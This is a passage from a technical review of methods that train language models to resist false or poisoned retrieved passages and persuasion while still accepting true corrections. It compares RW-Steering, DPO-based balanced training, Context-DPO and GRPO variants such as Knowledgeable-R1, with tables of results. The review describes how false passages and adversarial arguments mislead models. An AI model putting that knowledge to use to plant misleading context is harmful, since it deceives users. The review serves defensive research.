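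Some evidence fits this pattern well. One piece of fake news among twenty accurate pieces of text lowered GPT-4o's response quality by 23%. Qwen2 1.5B's score fell from 74.1 to 61.9 when one piece in twenty was bad, and only to 47.8 when nineteen were. On HotpotQA, the first false passage lowered Mistral's score by 52 points, and the next four together lowered it by only 29 more. A test with faulty code fits less well. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 100 to 90 when 5% of the code blocks had errors, and to 38 when 95% did.

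Wang and colleagues based their fitted curves on an experiment in which they showed models a mixture of advertisements for two car rental companies and asked for the probability of choosing each. The curves provide little evidence about factual belief, because a model may respond to advertisements for two equally acceptable companies quite differently than to passages that contradict a fact it learned in training.

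### How RW-Steering trains a model

Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 7,607 questions, each with relevant and inappropriate passages. The inappropriate passages include fake news, false facts from CounterFact, hate speech and private details about people. Only the first two types concern poisoned facts. GPT-4o wrote the questions and the reference answers.

The model is trained to list the numbers of the passages it considers reliable, then answer the question from those passages alone. A single token-by-token loss, the same one Yang and colleagues minimised, covers both the list and the answer. Because the list comes first, the model conditions on it when generating the answer. Wang and colleagues had also tried training the detection of bad passages in a separate stage, but this added little, and models often still used passages they had recognised as bad.

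The researchers then add examples with at most three bad passages, varying their positions and the total number of passages. They do this because the behavioural model implies that one or two bad passages among many good ones can still do much of the damage if the trained model overlooks them. The trained model therefore needs training on lightly contaminated contexts in particular.

GPT-4o scored the answers on consistency with the reference answer and on cleanliness, meaning the absence of bad content. Response quality is the average of the two scores. The next table gives mean response quality over 20 mixtures, from 0% to 95% bad passages, with 20 passages in each prompt. "Filtering" means the model first labels the passages, and a program removes those it labels as bad before the model answers.

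| Model | No training | Filtering | RW-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 55.8 | 61.4 | 76.2 |
| Phi-2 | 62.2 | 71.7 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 67.6 | 72.5 | 75.3 |

Wang and colleagues report a 39.8% improvement for their best model. This must be a relative figure, since Qwen2 gained about 20 points and the other two models gained 14 and 8. The steadiness of the scores is more impressive. With RW-Steering, Qwen2 stayed between 74.1 and 78.2 whatever the share of bad passages.

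Ordinary fine-tuning on a single mixture was not this stable. It worked about as well as RW-Steering when three passages were good and two were bad, as in training. On other mixtures its performance dropped, sometimes below that of the model without fine-tuning. Training on equal numbers of examples at every level of contamination made ordinary fine-tuning much more reliable, though Wang and colleagues object that nobody can predict the mixtures that will occur in practice.

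### What the RW-Steering scores reward

The size of the gain depends on who does the grading. Wang and colleagues had people score 100 samples and concluded that the automatic scores agree well with human judgement. For Gemma 2 2B, however, RW-Steering raised cleanliness from 55.3 to 85.5 in GPT-4o's scores but only from 70.0 to 80.0 in the human scores. The average of cleanliness and consistency rose by about 18 points in GPT-4o's scores and 8 in the human scores.

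The printed examples raise a more basic doubt, because a model can separate the good passages from the bad by source name alone. In both examples with 20 passages, every passage ends with a source name, such as the United Nations, the World Bank or USA.gov for the good ones and 4chan, Infowars or Breitbart for the bad ones. Sorting by name would work equally well whether one passage or nineteen were bad, which could explain the steady scores. The researchers attached these names to copies of the same few sentences, so the names don't show where the text actually came from.

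In one of these examples, the question is whether survival rates for prostate cancer are higher in the United States than in England. The rates in the good passages are 99% for Americans with an early diagnosis and 84% for men in England. After RW-Steering, Qwen2 correctly listed these passages as reliable but answered that the American rate is not higher. The paper presents this as a success. The reference answer is only that the rates are not 82% and 44%, the figures in the false passages, so a model can match it by rejecting those passages even if it ignores the good evidence.

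The other example concerns Barack Obama's margin of victory in a congressional district, which was 8.2 points in 2008 and 5.6 points in 2012. Qwen2 listed passages numbered up to 32, although the prompt contained only 20, and concluded that the margin neither rose nor fell. The paper counts this as a success too. Several of the passages labelled as bad correctly stated that the margin had shrunk. Two examples can't show how common such errors are among thousands of questions, but the researchers chose these two to illustrate the method at its best.

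Models trained with RW-Steering can still use good passages. On the questions built from CounterFact, untrained Qwen2 scored 49.8 for consistency without passages, and the trained model scored 79.1 with three good passages and two bad ones. Part of this rise could come from learning the style of the reference answers. The good passages also support long-established facts, such as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. No test isolates cases where a true passage corrects a wrong answer the model remembers.

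The added training examples could make such corrections harder. In all of them, the bad passages are a small minority, so a model could learn to distrust whatever a few passages say against many. It might then have rejected the news that Brady had signed with Tampa Bay, since a search in the first hours might have returned one true report and nineteen older pages that still placed him in New England. Dialectical Alignment's data could teach the opposite mistake of distrusting the majority. The steady scores at 95% contamination suggest that RW-Steering did not simply teach models to side with the majority, but the models may have relied on source names in those tests. Testing the trained model on one true report against many outdated pages, with the source names removed, would show whether it can still accept new information.

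## Preference training to resist and to accept

Preference training teaches a model to make a tempting wrong answer less likely relative to the right one. Dialectical Alignment and RW-Steering had no such wrong answer to train against. Researchers have used preference training both to make models resist false claims and to make them follow whatever is in a passage.

### Direct preference optimisation

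Most of this work uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains a model on preference pairs directly, without first training a separate reward model to score answers. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] ).

- x is the prompt, including any passage.
- y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one.
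- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability from a frozen copy of the model made before DPO began.
- β is a positive constant that sets how much a change in these probabilities counts.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The loss simplifies to log(1 + R^(−β)), where R is the factor by which the odds of y⁺ over y⁻ have grown since DPO began.

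In the Brady example, one pair has "Tampa Bay" as the preferred answer and "Patriots" as the rejected one. If the model starts with a probability of 0.30 for "Tampa Bay" and 0.60 for "Patriots", the odds are 0.5, R is 1, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training swaps the two probabilities, the odds rise to 2 and R rises to 4. With β at 0.1, a common choice, the loss falls only to 0.626.

*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) gives each pair's weight in the gradient as 1 − σ(β log R). This weight starts at 0.5, is still 0.465 after the swap, and would fall to 0.1 only once the odds had grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. A pair therefore keeps changing the model long after the model has begun to answer correctly. If every pair trains resistance, the model can end up far more resistant than the examples require.

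The loss also depends only on the odds between the two answers. If the probabilities fell to 0.10 for Tampa Bay and 0.05 for the Patriots, R would again be 4 and the loss 0.626, although the model would give some other response, possibly a refusal, 85% of the time.

### Building pairs from debates

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) introduces Persuasion-Balanced Training, which trains models both to resist and to accept persuasion. Its preference pairs come from debates between Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B about trivia questions with known answers.

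Each model first answers without seeing the other's answer, because otherwise the second tends to copy the first. The models then take turns persuading and listening. The persuading model writes three replies, one based on logic, one on emotion and one on its own credibility. The listening model writes two, one after being told to agree where possible and one after being told never to change its answer. Each reply starts a new branch of a tree, and a branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.

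A reply scores one point if its answer is correct, plus the scores of all the replies directly below it:

s(y) = correct(y) + Σ s(replies to y).

Suppose two models are asked which university Brady attended. Model A correctly answers Michigan and model B answers Ohio State. If A's next reply keeps to Michigan, it earns one point. B then writes three replies, and if two of them switch to Michigan and one repeats Ohio State, they add two points, for a total of 3. If A instead switches to Ohio State, its reply scores 0, and the branch ends because the models agree.

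A's two replies are siblings, meaning they answer the same turn. Preferring the one with 3 points over the one with 0 teaches the model to resist a false claim. B's replies are also siblings, and preferring a reply that concedes over the one that repeats Ohio State teaches the model to accept a correction. Another model first checks that the siblings in each pair give different answers.

Taken literally, the formula is flawed because longer branches collect more points. Suppose A starts with Ohio State and B with Michigan, the correct answer. If A accepts the correction, its reply scores 1 and the branch ends. If A repeats Ohio State, its reply earns nothing on its own, but B may then argue for Michigan in all three of its replies. That would raise the score of A's reply to 3, so the mistake would be preferred to the concession. Dividing each score by the number of replies it counts would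 fix this, since the mistake would score 0.75 and the concession 1.

There were more resisting pairs than accepting ones, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues discarded some to balance the two kinds, which left a final training set of 3,554 examples. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies for 240 steps, then applied DPO. They also trained the much larger Llama 3.1 70B on the same data, which came from two small models.

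### One-sided and balanced training

The test uses new debates of the same type. In half of them, the model's side has the right answer and the opponent proposes a wrong one, so the model should resist. In the other half, the roles are reversed, and the model should accept the correction. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Training | Should resist | Should accept | Overall |
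|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 25.28 | 65.60 | 45.44 |
| | Accept-only | 20.88 | 62.57 | 41.72 |
| | Resist-only | 64.69 | 22.40 | 43.55 |
| | Balanced | 53.00 | 59.23 | 56.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 27.11 | 59.23 | 43.17 |
| | Accept-only | 27.64 | 57.40 | 42.52 |
| | Resist-only | 54.67 | 19.44 | 37.05 |
| | Balanced | 61.73 | 60.21 | 60.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 54.52 | 61.50 | 58.01 |
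| | Accept-only | 41.69 | 66.21 | 53.95 |
| | Resist-only | 50.72 | 13.67 | 32.19 |
| | Balanced | 80.41 | 68.72 | 74.56 |

Resist-only training cut the acceptance of corrections by more than two thirds in the Llama models and by nearly as much in Mistral. Balanced training raised resistance in all three models and lowered acceptance only in Mistral, by about six points. That drop is about as large as the spread between Mistral's training runs, so it may be partly due to chance.

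Stubbornness only partly explains Llama 3.1 70B's drop from 61.50% to 13.67%. In some resist-only runs, the model learned to refuse to answer, which the DPO loss permits. After resist-only training, its accuracy on ordinary trivia questions, before any challenge, averaged 43.87%, down from 73.10%. This may also explain why training a model only to resist left it slightly worse at resisting.

Testing only on false claims would have hidden the problem with resist-only training and made it look like the better defence. On FARM, a set of conversations in which an adversary argues for misinformation, the untrained 70B model adopted the false claim 60.82% of the time. Balanced training reduced this to 22.69%, and resist-only training reduced it to 15.13%.

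Balanced training made the smaller models less accurate on trivia questions, even before a user challenged their answers. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 61.60% to 54.70%, and Mistral's fell from 53.53% to 50.03%. The 70B model's accuracy did not fall, and it stayed at about 73% when a user responded to its answers with "I don't think so. Are you sure?" Without balanced training, the 70B model's accuracy dropped to 40.10% after the same challenge.

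The training also made the order of speakers matter less. When the untrained 70B and 8B models debated as a team, the 8B model could lower the larger model's accuracy, depending on which spoke first. Switching the order changed the team's accuracy by 82.1% of the gap between the two models' individual accuracies. With a balanced 70B model, the change was 17.8% of that gap.

### How the trained model decides to switch

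Stengel-Eskin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the decisions of Llama 3.1 8B to learn what makes a balanced model change its answer. The regression used six features, including the probability the model assigned to its own answer, the probability it assigned to the opponent's, how confident each speaker sounded, and whether the opponent was right. It predicted 96.36% of the decisions correctly with all six features and 95.91% with the two probabilities alone.

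They conclude that the model compares the probabilities it assigns to the two answers and adopts the more probable one. The signs of the published weights fit this account only if the regression predicted keeping an answer rather than switching. How much the account explains depends on whether the debate was in the prompt when they measured the probabilities. If it was, the probabilities may mostly reflect a decision the model had already made.

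If the conclusion is right, the trained model will accept a plausible lie about something it knows poorly, such as the 45 mg olanzapine dose that GPT-4o accepted in the test by Wu and colleagues. It will also reject a surprising truth. If its memory gives the Patriots a probability of 0.70 and Tampa Bay 0.10, it will keep answering "the Patriots" in autumn 2020. In terms of Bayes' rule, the model uses the prior odds but omits the likelihood ratio, which depends on the source. Whether the opponent was right had no significant effect once the regression controlled for the two probabilities.

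A rule like this also needs reliable probabilities, which DPO can damage. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning gave Qwen3 4B well-calibrated confidence, meaning that answers with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time, while DPO on the same data made its calibration worse. The rejected answers to that experiment's trivia questions were empty strings, so pairs with realistic wrong answers might do less harm.

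Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tested how well balanced training works when a model has little knowledge to check claims against. They challenged Llama 3.1 8B's answers over three turns, correcting the wrong ones and arguing against the right ones. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which covers professional and academic subjects, and SALAD-Bench, which asks for the safe response to a sensitive request. GPT-4o mini wrote the ideal replies used for training, which refuted the false arguments and accepted the true ones. For corrections, the table gives the percentage that changed the model's answer in the direction of the argument. For false arguments, it gives the percentage that changed a right answer to a wrong one.

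| Questions | Training | Corrections accepted | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | None | 98.74 | 96.65 |
| | Resist-only | 14.35 | 6.57 |
| | Balanced | 89.44 | 73.54 |
| SALAD-Bench | None | 71.65 | 94.16 |
| | Resist-only | 1.22 | 0.67 |
| | Balanced | 70.33 | 13.98 |

Balanced training worked well on the safety questions, where the model lost few right answers and accepted corrections about as often as before. On MMLU-Pro, false arguments still overturned nearly three quarters of its right answers. The gap between the two columns roughly measures how well the model tells good arguments from bad ones. It grew from 2 to 16 points on MMLU-Pro but reached 56 on the safety questions.

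A likely reason is that a safe answer often looks different from an unsafe one, whoever argues for it. Right and wrong answers to an expert question have no such visible difference, and the model answered only about 37% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly on its own. Balanced pairs can only teach a model to use a difference between true and false claims that is already available to it. Warning the model to be cautious, without any training, changed almost nothing on MMLU-Pro.

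### From debates to retrieved documents

The results of Persuasion-Balanced Training carry over only partly to retrieved documents, because both debaters argued from memory about long-established trivia. A model can often recognise a right answer that it failed to produce, so a correct opponent could remind the trained model of something it half knew. A model trained before Brady moved to Tampa Bay cannot recognise a report of the move as correct in this way, because it never learned of it.

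A debater also has no publisher or date, so the training gives a model no practice in using them. In a debate, the model has already given an answer and must keep or withdraw it, whereas in retrieval it usually reads the passage before answering. Part of what it learned may therefore be how to treat its own earlier statements. The good results on FARM show transfer to new questions, but those tests are also conversations, so they don't measure transfer to retrieval.

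Huang and colleagues trained on passages directly. Their method, CR-DPO (confidence reasoning DPO), has a model argue both sides of a conflict and then learn which argument to prefer. It builds the pairs as follows:

1. The model answers a question from memory.
2. If the answer is wrong, the model receives a true passage and instructions to explain why the passage is right. This explanation becomes the preferred one.
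3. The researchers then tell the model, falsely, that the passage is wrong and its own answer right, and ask it to argue for that. This becomes the rejected explanation.
4. If the remembered answer is right, the model receives a false passage, and the roles of the two explanations are reversed.

The questions come from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA (which includes many obscure subjects) and RedditQA, which Huang and colleagues built from Reddit posts containing real mistakes. Each of the 17,895 training questions supplies two pairs, with different prompts and examples. A program discards the 2.1% of preferred explanations that don't end in the right answer. The loss also includes the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred explanation, so training can't succeed by making both explanations unlikely.

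The table compares Llama 3 8B before training, with the passage placed in the prompt, and after CR-DPO. FreshQA and ClashEval were not in the training data.

| Questions | Accuracy without a passage | With true passages | With false passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedditQA | 76.7 | 89.8 → 87.5 | 9.7 → 71.6 |
| TriviaQA | 69.7 | 96.0 → 85.3 | 12.0 → 61.0 |
| PopQA | 43.0 | 98.3 → 89.3 | 14.3 → 42.7 |
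| Natural Questions | 42.7 | 87.3 → 76.3 | 12.0 → 36.0 |
| FreshQA | 32.7 | 91.3 → 70.0 | 2.7 → 29.3 |
| ClashEval | 19.3 | 88.0 → 86.3 | 10.7 → 13.3 |

When given false passages, the trained model still answered most of the questions it could answer from memory. On RedditQA, whose false passages contain people's honest mistakes, it came within about five points of its accuracy without a passage. But training made true passages less useful on all six datasets. The largest loss, 21.3 points, was on FreshQA, which has the most questions about changing facts. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, training improves results on FreshQA only when more than about 44% of passages are false. On TriviaQA, the break-even share is about 18%.

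Most of this loss came from the reasoning procedure, which made the model doubt true passages, rather than from the preference training. Before training, Llama 3 8B scored only 66.0% with true passages on FreshQA when Huang and colleagues had it reason at length about whom to trust. CR-DPO raised that to 70.0%. Across the six sets, CR-DPO improved the average of true-passage and false-passage accuracy by 8.9 points over the same reasoning prompt without the training. True-passage accuracy fell on only one set, by 1.4 points.

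The training method and the explanations both seem to matter. In a version with one pair per question, replacing DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred explanations lowered scores by 5.5 points on average, and leaving out the explanations lowered them by 7.5. When training used only TriviaQA data, explanations from GPT-4o worked slightly worse than the model's own. GPT-4o's arguments rely on facts that Llama may not know, a problem that probably also hurt TinyDolphin in Dialectical Alignment.

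In these pairs, however, the passage is true exactly when the model's remembered answer is wrong, so a model can fit all of them by judging how reliable its memory is, without judging the passage. This works for obscure facts, where the model usually has low confidence in a wrong answer. It fails for Brady's team, because the outdated answer was right for nearly twenty years and the model is probably confident in it. Adding true reports that contradict confident memories would fix this, but the developer would have to collect them from events after the model's cutoff.

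### Rewarding the passage's answer

The same loss can train a model to do the opposite, as Bi and colleagues do in Context-DPO for the sake of context faithfulness.

The researchers had GPT-4 write short passages from Wikidata facts about well-known people and things, then swapped in false names. In one example, the English footballer Bobby Moore becomes an American and Željko Komšić becomes the leader of the United States. The question is who leads Moore's country of citizenship. The preferred answer contains reasoning from the passage that leads to Komšić, and the rejected one contains reasoning from real facts that leads to Charles III.

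On questions with one false fact, DPO raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 61.5% to 92.3% for Llama 2 7B, from 35.8% to 69.7% for Llama 3 8B, from 39.3% to 78.6% for Mistral 7B and from 24.0% to 74.3% for Qwen2 7B. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone raised Llama 3 8B only to 36.9%. This gain is surprisingly small, so poor fine-tuning settings may explain some of DPO's advantage.

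The training also improved in-context knowledge editing. MQuAKE tests whether a model can work out the consequences of edited facts. With five demonstrations, the four models answered between 58% and 75% of its questions as the edits required. After Context-DPO, all four scored between 80% and 83%.

Bi and colleagues' main result also measures resistance to poison, though they did not test it as a separate goal. All of those passages were false, so the share of answers that followed them is the rate at which a model adopted false answers. That rate roughly doubled for Llama 3 8B. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions without supplying a passage, scores changed by no more than about two points. The models retained the facts but became much more likely to follow a passage that contradicted them.

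Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KnowPO*, also reward following a passage that contradicts memory, but only if it is relevant. Each prompt contains four documents. In some prompts, one document answers the question, sometimes with an answer that GPT-4 made up. In the others, none does. The training uses three kinds of pair:

| Documents in the prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
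| One answers the question | The document's | The model's own, from memory |
| One answers the question | The document's | A wrong name from elsewhere in the documents |
| None answers the question | The model's own, from memory | A wrong name from the documents |

The method improved both abilities it targets. On questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension set, Baichuan2 7B followed the relevant document 80.64% of the time, up from 43.51%. Training on prompts with irrelevant documents also raised how often it kept its remembered answer among such documents, from 9.80% to 38.77%.

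That skill helps little against poison, because an attacker writes a planted passage to be relevant. On KNOT, where every conflicting document was false, training raised the share of answers that followed the document from 26.42% to 69.95% for Baichuan2 and from 49.66% to 77.03% for Llama 2 13B. Wu and colleagues had found a link between confidence and resistance in other models. Training weakened this link, so Baichuan2 lost some of the protection that strong memories give.

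Two findings from KnowPO apply to any attempt to balance resistance and acceptance. The researchers varied the ratio of pairs that reward following a document to pairs that reward ignoring one, from 1:5 to 5:1. As the ratio rose, the model followed relevant documents more often but was also more easily misled by irrelevant ones. They chose a ratio of 1:1. They also found that answer length affected the results. DPO is especially sensitive to length, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), and in the original pairs, answers from memory were longer than answers from documents. Without rewriting them to similar lengths, Baichuan2 followed relevant documents only 54.45% of the time, instead of 80.64%. A developer could easily think such a model had learned to resist poison when it had learned to prefer long answers.

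### The same pair in different contexts

If the training pairs always mark one kind of source as wrong, a model can learn to discount that source without learning to spot errors. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) used 1,834 pairs to train a model that reads text and images. The rejected answer in each pair was the one a misleading image supported. After training, the model followed images less when they came after the text, but when the text came last, its existing preference for the text grew stronger.

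Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, try to prevent this with a method called SCOPE. They test it on 1,000 questions, each asked with no added context, with a misleading hint, with a correct hint and with irrelevant text. Even GPT-5.5 answered 96.0% correctly without context but only 86.1% with a misleading hint.

SCOPE builds its training data from questions that a model answers correctly on its own but gets wrong after a misleading hint. It marks the correct response, including its reasoning, as preferred over the misled one, and attaches this pair to all four versions of the question with equal weight. Among the questions that Qwen3 4B answered correctly without context, the share it got wrong after a misleading hint fell from 35.0% to 16.3%. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share fell from 31.5% to 20.6%. Neither model lost accuracy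 on any of the other three versions.

DPO on the misleading versions alone did much worse. It slightly improved Llama's accuracy with misleading hints, but accuracy with correct hints collapsed, presumably because the model had learned to contradict hints. Adding pairs with correct hints removes that shortcut.

A model could still fit all of SCOPE's pairs by ignoring every hint, because the preferred answer is the same in all four versions and the model could already give it without help. The correct hints therefore stop the model from rejecting correct answers it can already give, but they don't teach it to give up a wrong one. For that, the training set also needs questions the model gets wrong on its own, with the correct answer preferred when a true passage supplies it. CR-DPO and Persuasion-Balanced Training both include such cases, and SCOPE could add them without changing its loss.

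## Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes new answers throughout training, whereas the answers in a preference pair are fixed before training begins. A program compares each final answer with a key and usually gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the rewarded ones. Nobody has to write an ideal answer or grade the reasoning, but the choice of key determines whether the model learns to follow a false passage or to resist it.

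### Learning from a group of answers

A widely used algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for training in mathematics. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. If answer i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one.

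Suppose it is autumn 2020, the prompt contains the true report about Brady, and the model writes five answers, two saying "Tampa Bay" and three saying "Patriots". The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.6 / 0.49 = 1.22 and each wrong one has −0.4 / 0.49 = −0.82. The table gives the result for every possible group of five.

| Right answers out of five | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
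|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.22 | −0.82 |
| 3 | 0.82 | −1.22 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −2.00 |
| 5 | 0 | – |

When all five answers are wrong, each reward equals the mean, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens when all five are right. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) notes that rewards of only 0 or 1 can leave a group uninformative in this way. This is a serious problem when training a model to resist poisoned context, because a model that nearly always follows false passages will seldom write the right answer. If it answers correctly 5% of the time, all five answers will be wrong in 77% of groups.

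To keep each step small, GRPO maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) × A ),

where ρ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. With δ at 0.2, a right answer brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses a second network, the critic, to estimate the reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, which roughly halves memory and computation, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026).

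### Rewarding the passage's answer

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, call a model trustworthy if it answers from the supplied text and ignores its memory. Their method, Trustworthy-Alignment, therefore trains context faithfulness. They took questions and passages from Natural Questions and replaced the right answer throughout each passage with another name of the same type. They then trained with PPO on these rewards:

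- +3 if the response contains the substituted answer and not the original one
- −3 if the response contains the original answer
- −1 if it contains neither

A response that gives the passage's answer but adds that it is probably wrong would earn −3, because it mentions the original answer. Further penalties discourage the model from drifting far from its starting point or endlessly repeating the same characters.

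The main test paired questions that each model could answer correctly from memory with passages containing a substituted answer. Llama 2 7B Chat gave the substituted answer in 46.00% of cases before training and 94.92% afterwards. For Vicuna 7B, the share rose from 48.80% to 91.22%. As with Context-DPO, these figures also show how often the models adopted false answers, and training roughly doubled that rate.

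Supervised fine-tuning on the substituted answers worked about as well, at 92.42% and 93.14%, but had worse side effects. Vicuna's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 19.18 to 12.96 after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 18.42 after reinforcement learning. The supervised models also began to give bare answers without a full stop, while the others kept their usual style. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on sentences it wrote itself.

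Results on two other datasets were mixed. On multiple-choice questions based on PopQA, accuracy rose by about ten points for the base version of Llama 2 and fell for the other two models. The paper reports identical scores for both, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

The method also needs a model that sometimes writes the rewarded answer by chance. The base version of Llama 2 made little progress for about 2,000 training episodes, then began to produce substituted answers. A model with 1.3 billion parameters reached only 24.04%.

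### Rewarding the true answer

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents Knowledgeable-R1, a method that rewards the true answer whatever the passage contains. Much of the evidence for it comes from ConFiQA, the collection of doctored passages that Bi and colleagues built to reward the false answer. Lin and colleagues mixed true and false passages in equal numbers.

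With this key, plain GRPO still has the problem of groups that fail completely. Knowledgeable-R1 gets round it by sampling some answers without the passage:

1. The model answers the question from memory several times. GRPO compares these answers with each other, which trains memory itself.
2. The model answers several times with the passage in the prompt.
3. The program takes the answers from step 1 and computes how probable the model would have found them with the passage in the prompt. It then pools their rewards with those from step 2 and trains the model on both sets under that prompt.

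Suppose that in autumn 2019, all four answers written with the false Chicago passage are "Chicago", while three of the four written without it are "Patriots". Plain GRPO on the first four would teach the model nothing because all four get the same reward. Pooling all eight gives a mean reward of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484, so each "Patriots" answer gets an advantage of 1.29 and each "Chicago" answer gets −0.77. The model therefore learns to give its remembered answer even when the false passage is in its context.

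Lin and colleagues also compare answers written with the passage against one another when computing their advantages. They wanted the model to prefer the passage when both sources are right, since text is usually newer than memory. To keep the model from abandoning its memory just because passages are often helpful, they multiply the negative advantages of remembered answers by a factor β between 0.01 and 1. On one part of ConFiQA, β fell to 0.01 within eight steps. With β that low, if the true Tampa Bay report made every answer from memory wrong, the model would be rewarded for "Tampa Bay" but hardly penalised for the remembered "Patriots".

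The next table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B on ConFiQA questions whose passages contain several false facts, split by whether the untrained model could answer from memory. The untrained model's accuracy on questions it could not answer from memory is calculated from the published overall scores.

| Memory | Passage | Before training | GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | True | 87.0 | 93.2 | 95.2 |
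| Right | False | 19.8 | 46.5 | 79.6 |
| Wrong | True | 59.7 | 72.2 | 69.1 |
| Wrong | False | 4.0 | 10.4 | 22.6 |

This is unusually good evidence that training a model to resist false context need not stop it from learning from true context. When passages were true, Knowledgeable-R1 correctly answered more of the questions the model couldn't answer from memory than the untrained model did, and only three percentage points fewer than GRPO. If errors on true and false passages are equally harmful, Knowledgeable-R1 beats GRPO overall once more than about 10% of passages are false. Its advantage was much smaller on ConFiQA's single-fact questions, where it scored 66.0% to GRPO's 62.5% when memory was right and the passage was false.

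Adjusting β accounts for much of the resistance and for the small loss in updating. Without this adjustment, accuracy fell from 79.6% to 52.2% on known questions with false passages and rose from 69.1% to 72.7% on unknown questions with true ones. A developer can also shift the balance between resistance and updating by giving twice as much weight to the answers written with the passage. Overall accuracy was then 78.0% with true passages and 32.7% with false ones, compared with 77.4% and 19.7% for GRPO.

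Lin and colleagues argue that their model learned a real boundary between good and bad context, rather than just how often passages were false in training. As evidence, they cite a version trained with only 1% false passages, which was still more accurate than GRPO on multi-hop questions with false passages. But the difference was small, 17.3% against 14.3%, and the training mixture clearly matters, since this accuracy rose to 29.3% with 25% false training passages and 43.9% with 50%. Accuracy with true passages also rose over the same range, from 72.1% to 75.1%.

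As with CR-DPO's pairs, a model could do well on this data by judging its memory rather than the passage. ConFiQA doesn't contain real changes like Brady's move, so the figures for unknown questions may overstate how well the model would accept news.

### Conflicts among passages

Knowledgeable-R1 helped less when true and false passages appeared together. Compared with GRPO, it gained one point on Qwen2.5 7B and lost about three on Llama 3.1 8B. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *KCR*, train specifically for such inter-context conflicts. Each question comes with two rival answers and a long passage in support of each. Another model reduces each passage to a chain of linked facts, and the model in training earns rewards for three things:

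- The final answer matches the key.
- The reasoning and the final answer resemble the same passage, whichever one it is.
- The reasoning resembles the correct passage in how far its meaning shifts from one sentence to the next, as measured by a single number.

On PopQA, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.2%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, it rose from 59.2% to 62.4%, a gain of only about four questions. Zheng and colleagues credit most of the gain to the third reward, which they call a logic reward. The name overstates what the reward measures, because a false passage can develop as smoothly as a true one, and the reward can be computed only because the key already identifies the correct passage. Rewards can also interfere with each other under GRPO. *G3PO* (2026) cites a finding that different combinations of rewards can produce identical advantages.

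### ReCon: balancing two kinds of conflict

Search systems encounter both kinds of conflict, so Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) trained on a mixture of the two in *ReCon*. They found that the kind with the stronger learning signal dominated the updates and left the other undertrained. Training on one kind and then the other did not help, because the model partly forgot the first.

They built the training set from ConflictBANK, whose passages a language model wrote to support true or altered facts from Wikidata. A no-context probe determined which passages each question received:

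| Type of conflict | Answer from memory | Passages in the prompt | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-context | Right or wrong | One supporting the true answer, one to three conflicting | Follow the supporting passage |
| Context-memory | Right | One to three conflicting | Keep the remembered answer |
| Context-memory | Wrong | One supporting the true answer | Accept the passage |

At each step, ReCon averages the absolute advantages over all answers of each type. If the averages differ by more than 0.005, it gives extra practice to the type with the smaller average, which it treats as the weaker one. This happened in about 90% of steps in the experiments.

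The mean absolute advantage measures how mixed a group's results are, so it is low both when nearly all answers are right and when nearly all are wrong. If a share p of the answers is right, it equals 2√(p(1 − p)), ignoring ε. That gives 0.98 for two right answers out of five, 0.80 for one or four, and 0 for none or all. The context-memory type could therefore give a weak signal because a model may nearly always accept a lone passage, which would make nearly all its answers right when the passage is true and wrong when it is false.

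ReCon gives the extra practice only on failures. It keeps a list of recent questions of the weaker type on which every answer was wrong, and draws some of them at random. For each one, it proceeds as follows:

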